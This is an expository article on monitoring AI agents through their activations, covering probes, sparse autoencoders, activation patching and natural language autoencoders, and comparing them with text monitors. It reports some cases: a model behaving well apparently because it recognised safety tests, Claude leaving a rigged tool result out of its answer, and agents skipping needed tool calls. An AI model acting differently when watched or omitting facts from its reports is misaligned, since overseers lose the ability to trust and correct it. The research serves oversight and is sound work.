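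Deletion's success rate works out to about 92% when the labelled cause came immediately before the action, but 30% when it came earlier. Repetition in the log probably explains part of the difference. *JoPA* (2024), a method that looks for influential combinations of tokens, is based on the observation that a model can often infer hidden text from what remains. If the user asks for a 2022 car and the agent repeats "2022" in its next two messages, hiding the user's request may barely change the action, even though the request led to it. An operator would have to hide all three mentions together, and a long log contains far too many combinations to try them all.

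## Do a model's activations reveal errors that its text hides?

An agent that answers without written reasoning still computes activations for every token. If those activations differ between right and wrong answers, a probe might catch mistakes an outside reader would miss. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave a reason to expect such a difference. A model writes one token at a time and can't take a token back. After "Pluto is the smallest", for instance, few correct endings remain, so the model may well write a false sentence. But people often follow a false statement with a correction, so registering that the sentence is false would help the model predict what comes next.

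Researchers tested this with 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network to tell true sentences from false ones using a language model's activations on five topics, then tested it on the sixth. On average, it classified 71% of sentences correctly for one language model and 83% for another. On 245 sentences that one of the models had written, accuracy was at most 64%, or 71% after they adjusted the threshold. GPT-4 got 84% of those sentences right just by reading them.

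### Building a probe

Later work mostly uses linear probes. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built theirs in six steps:

1. The model solves 100 competition mathematics problems, writing out its steps.
2. The researchers compare each final answer with the official one and label it right (0) or wrong (1).
3. They feed each problem and solution back through the model and save the activation vector at the last token for several layers.
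4. For each layer, they rescale the entries of the vectors to a common range and fit a logistic regression.
5. They choose the layer with the best AUROC in *cross-validation*, which means training on four fifths of the problems, testing on the rest, and repeating this until every problem has been in a test group.
6. They test the chosen probe on 200 other problems.

Logistic regression converts the linear score from earlier into a probability:

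probability of a wrong answer = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w* · *h* + *b*)</sup>).

It chooses *w* and *b* to make the known labels as probable as possible, with a penalty for large values in *w*. The penalty discourages fitting accidental patterns, which are common when *h* has thousands of entries and there are only 100 examples.

Suppose *h* had only two entries and training gave *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. Four new answers might then look like this:

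| Answer | *h* | *w* · *h* + *b* | Probability of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Wrong | (0.5, 1.0) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Right | (0.5, 0.0) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Right | (−0.5, 1.0) | −2.5 | 0.08 |

The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Labels are hard to get when nobody knows the right answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without them. They completed each yes-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and had the probe give each version a probability of being true, *p*<sub>yes</sub> and *p*<sub>no</sub>. The two should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. Training therefore minimises

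(*p*<sub>yes</sub> + *p*<sub>no</sub> − 1)² + min(*p*<sub>yes</sub>, *p*<sub>no</sub>)².

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Averaged over five models, this probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found settings in which such methods detected another prominent feature of the text instead of knowledge. They expect future unsupervised methods to have similar trouble, for example in distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

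### Wrong answers in mathematics

Yuan and colleagues got their best result with Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights. They compared the probe with other ways of predicting which of its answers to the 200 new problems were wrong:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | 0.95 |
| Self-consistency (agreement among five attempts) | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.72 |
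| The unlabelled probe of Burns and colleagues | 0.72 |
| Probability of the written text | 0.68 |
| Stated confidence | 0.67 |

When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model gave an average of 4.87 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones, so its ratings would do little to help a user spot wrong answers.

The probe did less well on other models. On new problems, its AUROC was 0.72 for a smaller Qwen model, 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 for a 7B reasoning model from DeepSeek. For Qwen models with 14, 32 and 72 billion weights, Yuan and colleagues report only cross-validation scores on the 100 training problems, which were 0.76, 0.96 and 0.98. Those scores may be too high, since the smallest model's probe scored 0.92 in cross-validation but 0.72 on new problems.

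They also applied a probe to the 3B model's activations at the end of the first written step. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the words in that step. They conclude from this gap that models detect their own errors early and conceal them.

The first-step result comes from 89 problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 0.84. On those problems, a probe on the full solution reached only 0.80, compared with 0.95 in the main test. The paper reports a sample of 200 for the text comparison, so the two classifiers may not have been tested on the same problems.

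### Hidden from which reader?

The text classifier weighted words by how often they appeared, so it couldn't check whether a calculation made sense. In one of the paper's examples, a farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the model has to work out how much the farmer collects in a week. It correctly finds 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7. The model rates its confidence at 5 out of 5, while the probe gives a 93% probability of an error. Anyone who reads the second step can see the mistake, though Yuan and colleagues present it as hidden.

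Anyone with the weights can recompute the activations from the text, so whether the text hides an error depends on who or what is reading it. A fair test therefore needs a good text reader. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger text classifier on 144,000 solutions from each of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The classifier used eleven features, such as how often the model checked its work or changed direction. It scored 0.78 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, while the activation probe scored 0.81 for both. Adding the probe to the text classifier raised the classifier's score by about 0.04, so the activations did help. But the gap between the probe and the text classifier was far smaller than the 0.20 that Yuan and colleagues found, although they compared only first steps.

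Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested early prediction on logic questions with Ouro-RLTT, a small looped model of the kind described earlier. The probe read the first 48 tokens of solutions that had not yet stated an answer and scored 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the model's token probabilities. A language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so the text contained much of the early warning.

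A model's written reasoning can leave out information that its activations contain. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes 107 cases in which removing articles from a forecasting model's input changed its forecast but not its reasoning. In 78.5% of them, the score from a probe on the model's activations moved in the same direction as the forecast. Someone comparing the two forecasts could have seen the change without a probe, but someone reading only the reasoning would have missed it.

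### Error or difficulty?

A probe can predict wrong answers by detecting hard problems, without any information about what went wrong. Suppose a model gets 9 of 10 easy problems and 2 of 10 hard ones right. A probe that scores every hard problem 1 and every easy one 0 has an AUROC of 0.85, counting ties as half. But it would give two attempts at the same problem the same score, even if one was right and the other wrong.

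Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two kinds of information:

AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems).

Here, λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same problem. A probe that detects only difficulty has an AUROC of 0.5 on those pairs. But if the test has one answer per problem, as in the main test by Yuan and colleagues, λ is 0 and the AUROC reflects only comparisons between different problems.

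Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 public solutions from DeepSeek-R1 was correct, using only the problem's difficulty, measured by how often the model's other attempts at it had succeeded. These predictions scored 0.87. Bulut then closely reconstructed an earlier study's probe, which read the activations after only four tokens of reasoning. It scored 0.85 across problems, but 0.50 within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts. A probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem scored no better than 0.56 on average, even after hundreds of tokens.

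Yuan and colleagues included a within-problem control, but only for full solutions. They sampled five attempts at each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong attempts at the same problem. They report Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The last column gives an approximate AUROC calculated from *d*, assuming both groups of scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

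| Model | Problems with both right and wrong attempts | *d* | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model, 7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83 for *d*, which doesn't match its table. For the DeepSeek model, wrong attempts scored slightly lower than right ones, though with 14 problems this could easily be chance.

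Another of their experiments supports this. They sampled twelve attempts per problem and had the probe pick the one it rated least likely to be wrong. For the 3B model, the probe's picks were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random picks and 75% for the most common answer. At least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems. A probe that could tell right from wrong attempts at the same problem with an AUROC of 0.95 should have come much closer to 88%, so most of that 0.95 probably comes from differences between problems.

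Some signal remains. When Subhnil and colleagues removed the effects of difficulty, length and three other variables, their probe's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger one. Kirin paired right and wrong answers to the same logic question, and the probe ranked 74% of the 73 pairs correctly. The same test on school mathematics was inconclusive.

Detecting difficulty is useful if an operator wants to send hard tasks to a person or a stronger model. It is less useful for finding careless mistakes in easy tasks, such as buying a car from the wrong year. It will also raise false alarms when the agent solves a hard task.

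### Diagnosis and cause

A signal is *diagnostic* if it predicts an error, and *causal* if changing it changes whether the error happens. Because of the causal gap described earlier, a probe's signal may be only diagnostic. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways to turn their probe's signal into better answers:

- **Steering.** They subtracted the probe's error direction from the activations while the model wrote. Accuracy rose by at most four percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered it by six points for the 3B model.
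- **Choosing among attempts.** As described above, the probe's picks were little better than random.
- **Self-correction.** Asking the model to revise every solution lowered accuracy by three points. Revising only the solutions known to be wrong raised it by one.
- **Activation patching.** They copied activations from a right attempt into a new attempt at the same problem. For the 3B model, accuracy fell from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of old and new activations reduced it to zero.

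They conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. Only steering and patching directly test whether it is causal, since the other two methods don't change the activations. The patching result is also hard to interpret, because an activation vector contains much more than the error signal, including information about what the model is about to write. Replacing the whole vector can therefore garble the text whether or not the error signal matters. When they subtracted only the error direction in the same test, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. These percentages fit a sample of 15 problems, so the model may have solved only two more.

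Patching can work in other settings. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied activations from runs with written reasoning into runs where the model answered at once. On average, 17% of the copied activations recovered the answer for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen2.5-7B. Steering along a probe's direction also corrected most of the invented actions in the web-agent experiment by Aghzal and colleagues. Steering along one direction may have had so little effect in mathematics because a wrong answer may result from many steps, whereas choosing an action from a list is a single decision.

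A probe's failure to find information does not prove that the information is absent or unused. Subhnil and colleagues cite a study in which steering changed a model's output in 5 of 72 cases where three decoding methods, one of them a probe, had failed to find the answer in the activations.

Kirin also failed to make the model generate better answers through steering, extra loops and several other methods. But accuracy was 4.2 percentage points higher on the 70% of answers kept using the probe. An operator can use a diagnostic signal to help decide what to review, even if it can't be used to correct errors.

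### Finding the faulty step

Repairing a run requires knowing where it went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues looked for this point by having the model continue partial solutions several times each. Some wrong solutions contained a step after which almost no continuation reached the right answer. In others, called near misses, the model could still recover at every point they checked.

The probe was worst at detecting the first kind. When it flagged every solution that it gave less than a 50% chance of being right, it missed 81% of this kind for the 8B model, compared with 47% of near misses. Raising that cutoff would catch more of both but also cause more false alarms. The probe may miss more of the first kind because a model can make a decisive mistake and still write an otherwise orderly solution, but the study didn't test this.

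No single probe located the decisive step better than a rule that used only the length of the solution, either. For the 4B model, a probe trained for this task came within two steps in 46% of cases, compared with 47% for the rule. Averaging several probes helped slightly with one training method. Better probes may exist, since the labels came from only a few continuations per step and a processing error often made the probes read the activations at a slightly earlier position than intended.

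### Prompted probes and sparse autoencoders

A plain probe can use only what the model happened to compute while it worked. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested two ways to improve on plain probes on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

A *prompted probe* adds a question to the end of the text, such as "Does this car match the user's request? Answer Yes or No". It then reads the model's activations at the last token, just before the model would answer. The question probably leads the model to gather the relevant information at that token. A prompted probe needs an extra pass through the model, whereas a plain probe can reuse the activations from the original run.

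In one test, the probes classified answers to short factual questions as right or wrong. With enough labelled examples, all of them did substantially better than asking the model directly, and prompted probes generally needed the fewest examples. However, Tillman and Mossing kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. All answers to a given question therefore had the same label, so a probe could succeed by detecting which questions the model couldn't answer. The model also had to judge answers without reasoning first, which probably hurt its performance.

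Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, made a similar comparison on mathematics with three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They prompted each model to judge answers, then compared its verdicts with the outputs of a probe on its activations from the same prompts. A reviewer who could check only 5% of answers would catch between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors by using the probe's ranking than by using the model's verdicts, with a median of 7.4.

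The second improvement uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that tries to undo superposition by breaking an activation vector into recognisable features. It has two parts:

*z* = TopK(*W*<sub>1</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>1</sub>)

*ĥ* = *W*<sub>2</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>2</sub>

The first part turns *h* into a much longer list, *z*, and TopK sets all but the largest entries to zero. The second part uses the remaining entries to build a vector *ĥ*, which training makes as close to *h* as possible. In OpenAI's version, *z* had about 512,000 entries, but only 64 could be nonzero for each token. Since the network can use so few at once, each entry tends to stand for something specific, such as a mention of a year.

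Tillman and Mossing took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. They kept the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. Using the highest value helps when a sign of error appears briefly. If a feature has the values 0, 4.2, 0 and 0 over four tokens, the classifier receives 4.2, while a plain probe at the last token may not detect the error.

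With many labelled examples, this worked about as well as a prompted probe and better than a plain one on most tasks. But the classifiers transferred poorly from English text to other languages. Subhnil and colleagues also cite a comparison on 113 datasets in which sparse autoencoders did no better on average than probes on the original activations. In another study they cite, between 45% and 90% of features that seemed to mark reasoning also responded when researchers inserted a few typical words into other text, so a feature's apparent meaning can be misleading.

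### Using a probe on a new task

All of these methods need suitable training examples. When Yuan and colleagues tested their mathematics probes on commonsense questions, the AUROC was 0.54 for the 3B model and 0.55 for the 7B model, barely better than guessing. Gulati and Wunder likewise conclude that such signals are not general measures of confidence. The operator of a used-car agent would probably need labelled runs from that agent or a very similar one. Those runs are harder to label than the examples in these experiments because a car search, unlike a mathematics problem, usually has no official answer.

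## Can mechanistic interpretability explain why an agent failed?

Aghzal and colleagues tested whether mechanistic interpretability could explain why their web agent invented page elements, such as the search box in the CarMax task. The agent took 2,071 actions in 300 episodes and invented 32.6% of them, even though its prompt listed the valid actions every time.

The *logit lens* converts the vector from an intermediate layer into word probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. It showed that before the model invented an action, the late layers converged on words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", often after the Chinese word for "search" appeared at layer 24. The model seems to have chosen a generic next action without matching it to the page. This describes the failure but doesn't explain why the list had so little influence.

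### Predicting and correcting the error

Although the probe described earlier could already predict invented actions at the end of the prompt, steering worked best slightly later, where the model starts to write the *selector*, the text that identifies a page element:

| Where the researchers steered | Invented actions corrected | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
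| Start of the selector field | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Start of the selector's value | 46.3% | 10.1% |

At the best setting, steering would reduce the number of invented actions in a set of 1,000 from 326 to about 95, correcting 278 but breaking 47 valid ones. However, "corrected" means only that the new action is on the list, not that it helps with the task. The percentages behind these figures are consistent with a test of 41 invented and 129 valid actions, so they are fairly imprecise. The steering strength also has to be right, since doubling it corrected nothing and broke 97% of the valid actions.

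### Looking for the responsible components

Aghzal and colleagues tried to find which parts of the network caused the error. They started with valid actions and disturbed one component at a time, either multiplying a feed-forward network's output by ten or adding random noise to an attention head. Disturbing most components had little effect. When the action went wrong, the agent often produced a garbled string, such as "VAR-1" followed by a row of zeros. The agent's natural errors were well-formed phrases such as "Search make, model, or keyword", so disturbing a component did not reproduce the failure.

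They then tried to correct invented actions by adjusting components in dozens of combinations. The best combination tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. They made these changes at the start of the selector's value, so the result should be compared with the 46.3% that steering corrected there, not with 85.4%.

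Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many components. That is probably right, although scaling whole components is a crude test. A single attention head can have several functions, so this test could miss a small circuit made of parts of several heads.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* is a more precise way to find where a model keeps the information behind a decision. The standard example uses two prompts that differ in one detail:

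1. The researcher asks which city the Eiffel Tower is in and saves the model's activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. The researcher asks the same question about the Colosseum, and the model answers "Rome".
3. The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again but replaces one activation vector, at one layer and token, with the saved vector from the Eiffel Tower run.
4. If "Paris" becomes more likely, that vector carries information about the landmark.

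The score for each position is

recovery = P("Paris" with the patch) − P("Paris" without it).

*Circuit discovery* uses many tests of this kind to find a small group of components that accounts for the behaviour.

Web-agent runs that differ in only one detail are hard to find. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list and running the step again. The agent invented an action in only 38% of cases. The runs also diverged immediately. At the next step, both chose the same element 28% of the time, and their pages had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical vocabulary. A vector from one page can't simply replace its counterpart from another, because it no longer belongs to the same computation.

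They therefore used noise instead of a second run. In cases where the agent had written "Search", they added noise to one part of the prompt, then restored the original vectors one at a time. The probability of "Search" was 0.67 with noise in the task description but only 0.33 with noise in the action list, so the list clearly influences the error.

Restoring a vector at layer 27 then raised the probability by 0.36, nearly a full recovery. But layer 27 is the last layer, just before the model converts the vector into a word, so restoring the whole vector there should bring back the original answer regardless of where the model made the decision. Restoring only an attention or feed-forward output recovered at most 0.08. The experiment therefore identifies an important part of the prompt but not the property of the list that led to "Search".

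The relevant part of the prompt also varied. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before. Blurring the list made little difference in those steps, because the model could copy the element from its action history. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a general mismatch between current interpretability techniques and systems whose outputs become later inputs. Researchers can still study a single step on its own, because its prompt is fixed. A mistaken plan that develops over several steps is harder to study.

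### A new prompt format

Aghzal and colleagues tested whether the steering direction represented invented actions in general by changing the action list from JSON, a structured data format, to a numbered list while keeping the tasks the same. The original direction corrected 58.1% of invented actions, down from 85.4%, and still broke 7.0% of valid ones.

They conclude that the direction mixes information about invention with information about the format. This is a natural result of training the probe only on JSON examples, because nothing penalised it for relying on patterns that exist only in JSON prompts.

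The order of the output may also matter. In the JSON format, the model writes the selector before the element's visible text. In the new format, the model names the element by writing its visible text before it reaches the selector, so steering at the selector may come too late. Steering earlier in the new format would help separate the two explanations.

A sparse autoencoder did not reveal cleaner features than the probe did. Aghzal and colleagues used a pretrained one with 131,072 features and looked for those that differed most between invented and valid actions. The top ten mostly promoted unrelated words. The researchers note that such autoencoders learn from ordinary text, which may contain few examples of tracking a goal or choosing a tool. But they looked only at layer 27, whereas steering worked best at layers 17 and 18, so useful features may exist at other layers.

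### A circuit behind a wrong calculation

Explanations are easier to find in narrower tasks. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, examined single steps of written reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B. Their method has four stages:

1. They replace each feed-forward network with a *transcoder*. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the network does to its input, so it can take the network's place.
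2. For each reasoning step, they trace influence backwards from the output. The result is an *attribution graph*, whose points are tokens, features and possible outputs, and whose links show how strongly one affects another.
3. They summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active and how densely they are connected.
4. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

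| Task | AUROC from the graph | Best method using output scores | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| True-or-false expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The graphs clearly contain information that the other methods missed, but the classifier would work poorly as an alarm. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in the true-or-false task, it has to flag 79% of the correct ones. Only 0.2% of the steps in that task were wrong, so in 10,000 steps it would catch 19 of the 20 errors and raise about 7,900 false alarms. It also transferred badly. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on the school problems, although one trained on all three tasks reached 0.71.

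The graphs are more interesting as explanations. In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It found 5 + 9 = 14 but then calculated 7 × 14 = 98, when it should have added 7 first. The graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

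The web-agent study lacked this kind of explanation, which identifies a feature and shows that the error disappears without it. It does not explain why the feature was so active at that moment. The researchers corrected another error by strengthening a feature, but they have no success rate for such corrections and consider the method too resource-intensive for practical use. The graphs also describe a version of the model with transcoders, which only approximates the original.

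### Signals before a tool call

Mechanistic tools can also support a monitor without fully explaining the agent's behaviour. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained classifiers to read an agent's activations just before it acts and predict whether the step requires a tool. The classifiers use features from sparse autoencoders, so an operator can see which features led to a warning. The predictions were right in 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B.

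In a further test, GPT-OSS skipped 34.2% of the tool calls it needed to make. The classifier flagged about 75% of these omissions, which could be useful because a skipped call leaves no entry in the log.

It is less clear that the classifier detects anything about the model's decision. In the main test, it recognised 74% of all steps that needed a tool, and almost the same share of the skipped calls. Its score may therefore reflect what the task requires, which a reader could also judge from the conversation. The labels of its strongest features, such as "numbers and numerical data", fit this interpretation. Tatsat and Shater compare their classifiers with text monitors only qualitatively, so the study doesn't settle the question.

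They also removed the ten most important features for GPT-OSS, which changed the classifier's prediction in 4 of 10 test steps. They acknowledge that this shows what the monitor relies on, not what makes the agent call a tool. Classifiers on the raw activations were more accurate on the same data than those on the readable features.

A second classifier rated the risk of each tool call. It was 90.3% accurate for GPT-OSS, but labeling every call low-risk would have been 88.8% accurate. The classifier found 49 of the 69 high-risk calls.

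### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers must inspect features to work out what they mean, but newer methods train a language model to describe activations directly. An *activation oracle* is a copy of the model that has been further trained to answer questions about activation vectors placed in its prompt. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that these oracles matched or outperformed earlier interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks.

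A *natural language autoencoder* needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model. A *verbaliser* turns an activation vector *h* into a short text, and a *reconstructor* turns the text back into a vector *ĥ*. Training minimises the average of

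‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

the squared distance between the two vectors. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, an English description takes the place of the code in a sparse autoencoder. Nothing in the formula requires readable English, so the researchers first train both copies on ordinary text summaries.

In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model processed the question, and they outweighed the feature for the tool's 92.

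This explains a specific omission in an agent's report, and two methods lead to the same explanation. The case is favourable, though, because it involves one short calculation, one tool call and a discrepancy the researchers had planted.

In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The language of the reply appeared in the descriptions well before the model began to answer, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. Few explanations of model behaviour are confirmed this well by outside evidence.

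The descriptions also contain false statements. Given a text about Korean history, the verbaliser named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the input, because there is no text to compare with a claim about the model's reasoning.

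With oracles, the question can also suggest an answer. In Anthropic's tests, simple rewording raised or lowered their scores by about ten points. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation represents and what an oracle can put into words, so a missing answer is not conclusive either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using the descriptions to form hypotheses and then testing those with other methods. Unlike Watson's reconstructions, the descriptions at least come from the activations of the run in question.

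### Models that don't explain themselves

Interpretability would be most valuable when a model's own explanation is missing or wrong. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small models whose decision rules were known. Each model made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a rule that depended on one to four of the ten pieces of information it was given. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and others learned no explanation.

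A language model received ten of a model's decisions, worked out a rule, and a second language model used that rule to predict the other decisions. In some conditions, it also received the model's explanation or the output of one interpretability tool. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions:

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation trained | Correct explanation | False explanation |
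|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself correctly. When the explanation was missing or false, only methods based on *gradients* helped consistently. A gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if part of the input changed slightly. Relevance patching, a refinement of this idea, added about four to five points in those cases.

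Zhong and colleagues also found that gradient scores mostly reflected whether a piece of information affected the decision. The other tools' scores reflected this only weakly, and some mainly reflected which piece was being scored. This is an example of the causal gap described earlier.

Even the gradient methods' advantage was modest. A simple program with no access to the model's internals scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions by searching for rules that fitted the ten decisions and taking a majority vote. The program did have an advantage, because the form of the rules was built into it. Relevance patching was better at identifying which pieces of information mattered, but this often didn't lead to the exact rule. With rules that used four pieces of information, every method was right only about 57% to 61% of the time.

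The models had just 2 billion weights, and the ten decisions were a random sample. An auditor who could choose the cases might learn far more by changing one piece of information at a time. *Pando* also doesn't cover activation oracles or natural language autoencoders. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail their test are unlikely to succeed in real audits, which will be harder. That seems reasonable for finding a general decision rule, but it is less clear for a single failure such as the 98 in the arithmetic example, where the researcher already knows which step went wrong.

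### What interpretability should aim for

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses *proxy tasks*, measurable problems that stand in for a larger safety goal. It tries the simplest methods on them first, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probes and steering, and develops more complex ones only if those fail.

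The change came partly from disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The Google DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but this revealed little about what they were useful for. Tests on actual tasks were more informative: the team had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to transfer better to new data, and they mostly didn't. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. It also says that most existing techniques struggle with agents and long chains of thought.

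Nanda's (2025) talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* uses an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers used steering to suppress this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They derived the steering direction from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

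Proxy tasks can also measure understanding, for example by having a researcher predict which small change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The web-agent study did well at correcting errors but would probably fail this test. A good explanation of the invented search box should let the researcher predict whether the error disappears when someone shortens the action list or renames the "Shop" link.

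In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objected that major discoveries usually come from curiosity and can't be justified in advance by their uses. Newton and Darwin, for instance, could hardly have predicted what their theories would change. Others replied that most progress comes from small, practical steps. The team calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and wants some of that work to continue.

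Natural language autoencoders, which appeared five months later, offer evidence for both sides. Their training did not target a particular failure, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested them on the practical task of helping an auditing agent find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. With the autoencoder's descriptions, the agent could identify the root cause without seeing the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

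## Which method detects more when both are tested on the same cases?

In direct tests, probes have sometimes beaten text monitors and sometimes lost to them. Much depends on the kind of fault and on how strong a text monitor the researchers chose. In principle, white-box monitoring should detect more, because a model's text comes from its activations and so can't contain more information about the model's own state than they do.

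### What the text can lose

The argument rests on the *data-processing inequality*. Let *Y* be a fact about the model, *h* its activations and *Z* its text. If *Y* affects the text only through the activations, then

I(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ I(*Y*; *h*).

Here, I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

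Suppose half of a company's used-car agents favour one dealer because of their training, and the other half simply take the first car on the page. In a test, the favoured dealer's car comes first, so every agent picks it. If the activations always reveal which kind of agent it is, they carry 1 bit. Agents with the preference mention the dealer half the time, and the others never do. A monitor therefore learns the answer from a quarter of the texts. In the rest, there is still a one-in-three chance that the agent has the preference, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The text carries

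1 − 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.31 bits.

No analysis of these texts can recover the other 0.69 bits. But a black-box monitor could soon tell the agents apart if it could run them again with a different car at the top. In *The Oversight Gap*, monitors did no better than chance on questions that a single transcript could not answer. Six models were right every time when they received a second run or another reference, plus an explicit rule for comparing the two.

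The inequality favours activations only for facts about the model itself. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) shows that the order reverses for facts about the conversation, such as whether a page showed the year 2021. The transcript contains the answer, while the activation vector at any one token may have lost it. Even for facts about the model, someone with the weights could recompute the activations from the transcript, so activations can add only what they reveal about the weights, such as a trained preference for a dealer. If the dealer's page states the wrong year, both the text and the activations will reflect the error, so only an outside check can expose it.

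The inequality also describes only how much information is present, and a monitor may not be able to extract all of it. A probe reads activations from certain layers and tokens and learns only to predict the labels it was trained on. A language model that reads the text can use general knowledge and reason about the run.

Denamganaï measured how much gets lost when another model turns activations into words. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote one true description and eight false ones that differed in one or two claims. An LLM judge then had to pick out the true one. To allow for clues in the descriptions themselves, Denamganaï compared each score with a floor, the score when the judge received evidence from an unrelated conversation:

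gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

The judge gained 92% to 100% with the transcript. The same judge gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B with a natural language autoencoder's account of the activations, and 19% with an activation oracle's account.

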